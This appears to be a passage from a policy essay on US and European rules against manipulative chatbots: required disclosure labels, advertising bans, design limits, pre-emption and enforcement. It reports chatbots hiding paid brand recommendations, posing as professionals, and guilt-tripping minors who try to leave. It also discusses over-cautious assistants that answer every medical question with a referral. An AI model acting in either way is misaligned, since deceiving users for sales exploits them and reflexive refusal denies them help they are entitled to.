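Companies might respond to a ban by making their chatbots too cautious. If regulators fine them for each violation, and detectors raise thousands of false alarms, their safest option is an assistant that never asks about injuries and answers every medical question with "please consult a professional". That would deprive the runner with a sore heel of good advice and lonely users of a sympathetic listener. Browning cites a study of 1,006 students who used Replika, in which more than 63 per cent said it had reduced their loneliness or anxiety. They had chosen to use the app, so others might benefit less, but some users could still lose real support.

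A narrow ban need not do this. The reply about plantar fasciitis would remain legal because it contains no claim to a qualification. De Freitas and colleagues' results also suggest that a companion chatbot can be supportive without trying to keep users from leaving. Flourish used none of the tactics in 200 goodbyes, and the hint about one more thing made people stay longer but did not make them expect to enjoy the conversation more.

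But Flourish is only one app, and it is a public benefit corporation that sold no premium extras at the time of the study. Companies that depend on advertising or subscriptions would have more to lose.

The objection is strongest for intimacy probing, since a company can't easily prove that it asked a question out of care. Lawmakers could answer it with a safe harbour, a legal protection for companies that meet stated conditions. An assistant could ask any question, as long as the company kept to the People-First Chatbot Bill's limits on using the answers. Regulators could handle accidental violations by penalising a high rate of them in a random sample of replies, rather than each one. A company would then not have to make its chatbot cold to avoid a fine for one bad reply.

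## Can such rules be enacted and survive in court?

Even a well-defined ban achieves little if the legislature exempts the most popular chatbots or a court strikes it down. American courts would mainly ask whether the rule violates the First Amendment, which protects advertising, though less strongly than political speech. They apply different tests to required labels, advertising bans and limits on a chatbot's design.

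### Required labels

Courts review requirements to state facts most leniently. In *Zauderer* (1985), an Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but didn't mention that they would still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state discipline him for the omission. Under that ruling, a state can make advertisers give "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome.

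A requirement to disclose that Brand A paid for a recommendation should easily survive a court challenge. The state wouldn't have to prove that the disclosure changes what runners buy, which helps because the "Sponsored" label in the Princeton bookshop had no clear effect on choices. A requirement to quote the shop's instruction to favour Brand A should also survive, because the quotation is a fact about the product.

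A compulsory warning such as "This chatbot may manipulate you" would be riskier, because companies would dispute it. A spoken notice longer than the recommendation itself could also fail in court. In 2019 a federal appeals court blocked a San Francisco rule that gave a health warning a fifth of the space in soft-drink ads, because a warning half that size would apparently have worked. Courts would review a notice on a political campaign's chatbot, like the one in the British experiment, more strictly than a commercial one, though the Supreme Court has upheld laws that require political ads to name their sponsors.

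### Limits on advertising

When a law restricts advertising instead of requiring it to disclose facts, courts use the stricter test from *Central Hudson* (1980), a case about a ban on ads that promoted electricity use. Misleading ads get no protection. To restrict truthful ads for legal products, the government must show that the restriction directly advances a substantial government interest and isn't much broader than necessary.

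Courts are therefore unlikely to strike down a ban on falsely claiming to be a podiatrist in order to sell shoes. The People-First Chatbot Bill's ban on implying that a chatbot's advice is equivalent to a professional's is more vulnerable to a legal challenge, because it would also cover accurate comparisons.

It is harder to predict whether courts would uphold bans on advertising to minors. In *Lorillard* (2001), the Supreme Court struck down Massachusetts rules that kept outdoor ads for cigars and smokeless tobacco at least 1,000 feet from schools and playgrounds. The Court accepted the aim of protecting children but objected partly because the rules would have barred such ads from about 90 per cent of the state's three largest cities, keeping them from adults too. Senator Markey's bill avoids most of this problem by banning chatbot ads only for users the company knows to be minors. The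 government would still have to explain why a label isn't enough. The Princeton result on labels provides some evidence for that, but only about adults.

Limits on using chats to choose ads could also face free-speech challenges. In *Sorrell* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions for marketing but let researchers and others use them. A rule that forbids using chats for ads but allows most other uses would have the same weakness. A privacy law that restricted nearly every secondary use of chats would be easier to defend.

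### The two California rulings

Rules on how a product works might avoid these tests if courts decide the rules regulate conduct rather than speech. The most useful guidance comes from two disputes between California and NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, Washington, Oregon and six other states, decided only whether to block the laws while the cases continue, so neither ruling is final.

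In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law meant to make social media less addictive for minors. The court blocked a rule against showing minors how many likes a post had received. Because the rule forbade a particular message, the like count, the court applied strict scrutiny, which requires the government to use the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. Encouraging websites to offer optional filters would have been less restrictive. The court left in place a requirement to make minors' accounts private by default, because that requirement applied regardless of what the posts said.

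The law's limits on personalised feeds also survived, mainly because NetChoice had not provided enough information about the algorithms. The court reasoned that an algorithm is more likely to count as expression the more it carries out human editorial decisions, and that one responding solely to what users do probably doesn't count.

Under this distinction, a hidden instruction to praise Brand A expresses someone's message, but a system that learns by trial and error which pitch makes runners buy may not. Courts might therefore review a rule against tuning chatbots for sales less strictly than a rule about what chatbots say. A company could reply that its system writes sentences, unlike a feed that only sorts other people's posts.

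In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (March 2026), the Ninth Circuit ruled on California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a privacy and safety law for children. The court lifted the block on the law's definition of covered businesses and on a requirement to estimate users' ages. It kept the block on four limits on the use of children's data and on a ban on certain "dark patterns", which are interfaces that undermine users' choices.

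Part of that ban barred a business from using dark patterns to lead a child into any action the business had reason to know was "materially detrimental" to the child's well-being. The court found this too vague because it could cover anything from financial exploitation to lost sleep or hurt feelings. A business with millions of young users could be liable for the reaction of any one of them.

California could delete the vague terms and keep the ban on manipulation, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity*. *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* (Johnson, 2026) also treats the rulings as a guide for legislators. EPIC and Johnson are both sympathetic to such laws, and Johnson filed a brief on California's side, but the court did object to these provisions' wording, not their purpose.

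Washington's list of eight manipulative techniques is more specific than California's ban, though a company could still ask how much praise is "excessive". Regulators can clarify some of these terms later. Colorado's law, for example, requires "reasonable measures" against chatbot replies that simulate emotional dependence in conversations with minors. Tobey and colleagues report that the state's attorney general proposed rules in August that list what would count as reasonable measures, including effective testing, monitoring and fixing of problems.

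### Would a compelled audit report survive?

California's design code also required businesses to write reports on the risks their services posed to children. The Ninth Circuit blocked this requirement in 2024, and it remains blocked. The court held that the requirement regulated speech because businesses had to give opinions on whether their content might harm children. In the social media case, a lower court blocked a requirement that services disclose each year how many minors used them, and California didn't appeal.

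Opponents of persuasion audits can argue that a compulsory report on a chatbot's manipulativeness would force a company to condemn its own product in the state's terms. Supporters can reply that an audit measures sales behaviour, and that a finding such as "the instruction raised sponsored purchases by 18 percentage points" is as factual as a line in a company's accounts. The company also wouldn't have to express an opinion, because an independent auditor would write the report.

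Supporters seem to have the better argument if the auditor gives a regulator figures and documents. A law that made companies publish their own views on "harm" or "manipulation" would probably fail in the Ninth Circuit. Even a requirement to report plain numbers carries some legal risk, as the blocked count of minors shows.

### Would a ban on a conversational style survive?

Washington and Oregon forbid companion chatbots from acting hurt when a minor wants to leave. These bans resemble the rule on like counts because whether a reply is legal depends on its content. A company could also argue that characters in novels and games often plead with people. In *Brown* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors and did not accept that interactivity made games different from books.

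The states could answer that a chatbot's reply isn't speech under the First Amendment. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had confided in a companion chatbot. The judge was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech group FIRE, criticises the judge's analysis as cursory. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* explains that the judge did let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. That right alone might defeat a ban.

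The ruling came early in the case. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *Just like a bad suitor, AI personalities can be dangerous*, before an appeals court had decided the question.

A narrower ban would be safer in court. If a chatbot tells someone who is cancelling a paid subscription "Please don't leave, I need you!", a state can argue that this is a misleading sales pitch, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. The same words in a role-play that the user requested are closer to fiction. Congress may have to draw such distinctions too. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) calls the CHATBOT Act an early test of whether Congress can write rules that survive First Amendment challenges, since many state laws on children's online safety have failed to do so.

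### Can the federal government override state laws?

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, even a state law that satisfies the First Amendment. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge "onerous" state AI laws in court. He also threatened in the order to withhold federal broadband money from states that kept such laws. But an executive order cannot pre-empt state law, as Baker Botts' *AI Chatbot Regulation* explains. Only Congress or a federal court can do that, so state chatbot laws remain enforceable until one of them acts.

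By late June 2026 most of the order's plans were behind schedule. Only the Justice Department had met its March deadline, according to a commentary by a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom (WLF, 2026). The Commerce Department had not published its list of onerous laws, and the Federal Communications Commission was waiting for that list before considering a national disclosure standard.

The task force did have one early success. In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over a law on discrimination by AI systems, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. The state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and a court blocked the law three days after that. Colorado's legislators then advanced a narrower replacement. The case is weak evidence about chatbot rules, since the law concerned a different subject and the task force relied on a private company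 to sue first.

The order may have influenced legislators more than courts. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that White House officials had pressed Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to change their AI bills. Georgia legislators set their companion-chatbot bill to take effect only in summer 2027, which gave Congress time to act first, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia lawmakers eye AI laws amid warnings from the White House* (2026). Nebraska and Georgia still passed chatbot laws.

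Congress has been reluctant to override the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would pre-empt state laws on developing AI models, but only for three years. It would not affect laws on how companies deploy and use AI, so states could still require "Sponsored" labels and ban chatbots from posing as podiatrists. A state ban on training models with rewards for making sales might not survive, because it could count as regulating development.

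A commission of House Democrats and others soon opposed the draft. WLF reports that even Anthropic, which would benefit from having fewer laws to follow, wanted any pre-emption to be narrow. There was still no federal law governing AI systems in September, when NPR published an investigation into who was writing the state laws.

### Which chatbots does a law cover?

NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) found that the technology industry played a large part in drafting many state chatbot bills. Some of those bills became law in 2026 and will exempt a majority of the most popular chatbots. The exemptions matter because a general-purpose assistant can befriend a teenager or recommend a product as easily as a companion app can.

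Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared six similar bills in March. Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could leave out products from Google and Meta. Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii.

A definition can also exclude a product without an explicit exemption. California's law covers chatbots that give humanlike responses, can sustain a relationship and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have the broadest definitions, according to *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). Their laws cover any publicly available AI service that primarily simulates human conversation, whether or not its maker designed it for companionship. The table shows how these definitions and the House disclosure bill might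 apply to four products. The entries are interpretations, not court decisions.

| Product | California's definition | The broad state definition | House disclosure bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app | Covered | Covered | Covered if it has more than 50,000 monthly users |
| General-purpose assistant with its own app | Arguable | Probably covered, unless an exemption applies | Covered if large enough |
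| Assistant inside a social media app | Arguable | Exempt if the law excludes chatbots housed in another service | Covered if large enough |
| Sports shop's assistant | Probably exempt | Probably exempt as a business tool | Covered if large enough |

Google and the bills' sponsors did not answer Transformer's questions about the exemptions. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, reported seeing no model bill, and said Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" in discussions of individual provisions. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* argues that chatbots need no new federal regime that duplicates existing law, and that the government can apply or amend existing rules to address specific harms.

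Some exemptions are sensible, such as not requiring a suicide-prevention protocol for a chatbot that tracks parcels. Exempting an assistant because it is built into Instagram is harder to justify, since a teenager can have the same conversation there as in a separate app.

The industry has also lobbied openly. In the first half of 2025, the Chamber of Progress and another trade group, TechNet, each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying in California, according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*. That money covered many bills, including two on companion chatbots. Governor Newsom signed the milder one and vetoed the other, which would have restricted minors' access to companions. The sums are small for companies of this size and do not prove that lobbying caused the veto. But several states modelled their bills on the one Newsom signed,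 which consumer advocates consider friendly to the industry.

### Who can enforce the rules?

Most state chatbot proposals would be enforced by the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. The Future of Privacy Forum lists measures in California, New York and Washington that would also let individuals sue. Under the most restrictive of the six bills that Transformer compared, only the attorney general could act. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, warned that attorneys general may lack the staff for enforcement and often have to ask for money. Businesses generally object that letting individuals sue encourages frivolous claims.

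Suppose a shop hides a payment from Brand A and 100,000 runners each overpay by $30. Hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over $30, but a class action would combine their claims and put $3 million at stake. If the law also set statutory damages of $1,000 per person, regardless of loss, the total would be $100 million. A sum that large could deter hidden payments, but could also push a company to settle a weak case. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) warns businesses about statutory damages and potential class actions.

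Private suits also have limits. Many companies' terms of service require customers to arbitrate disputes individually. Federal courts award damages only to people who suffered a concrete harm, so a runner who would have bought the same shoe at the same price might have no case there. Private plaintiffs usually can't demand a company's documents until they have sued, but an attorney general can often demand them before suing, so public enforcement is the more promising starting point for hidden instructions.

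Attorneys general can also act without a chatbot law. Kentucky's attorney general has brought a chatbot case under existing laws on data privacy and on unfair and deceptive practices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*.

### Why Europe's obstacles are different

European courts also protect commercial expression, but they give legislators more room to restrict it. The EU bans tobacco advertising in newspapers and online, and its highest court upheld that ban in 2006. A ban on paid chatbot recommendations to minors would probably survive there if it were proportionate to the harm.

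Europe's difficulty is getting adequate rules into force and applying them. The AI Act bans manipulation only when it involves significant harm, which excludes most cases where a chatbot persuades someone to overpay for shoes. The Digital Fairness Act could cover smaller losses, but it is still a proposal, and companies would normally get time to prepare after it passed. National authorities would do much of the enforcement, and their budgets and technical skills vary widely. Several governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that enforce the AI Act.

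Cases against large companies can also take many years. In 2010 the European Commission began investigating whether Google's search results favoured its own shopping service. It fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. A shopping chatbot could go through dozens of versions in that time. A 2020 directive lets consumer organisations sue on behalf of groups of consumers without waiting for a regulator, but they would still need evidence of the hidden payment.
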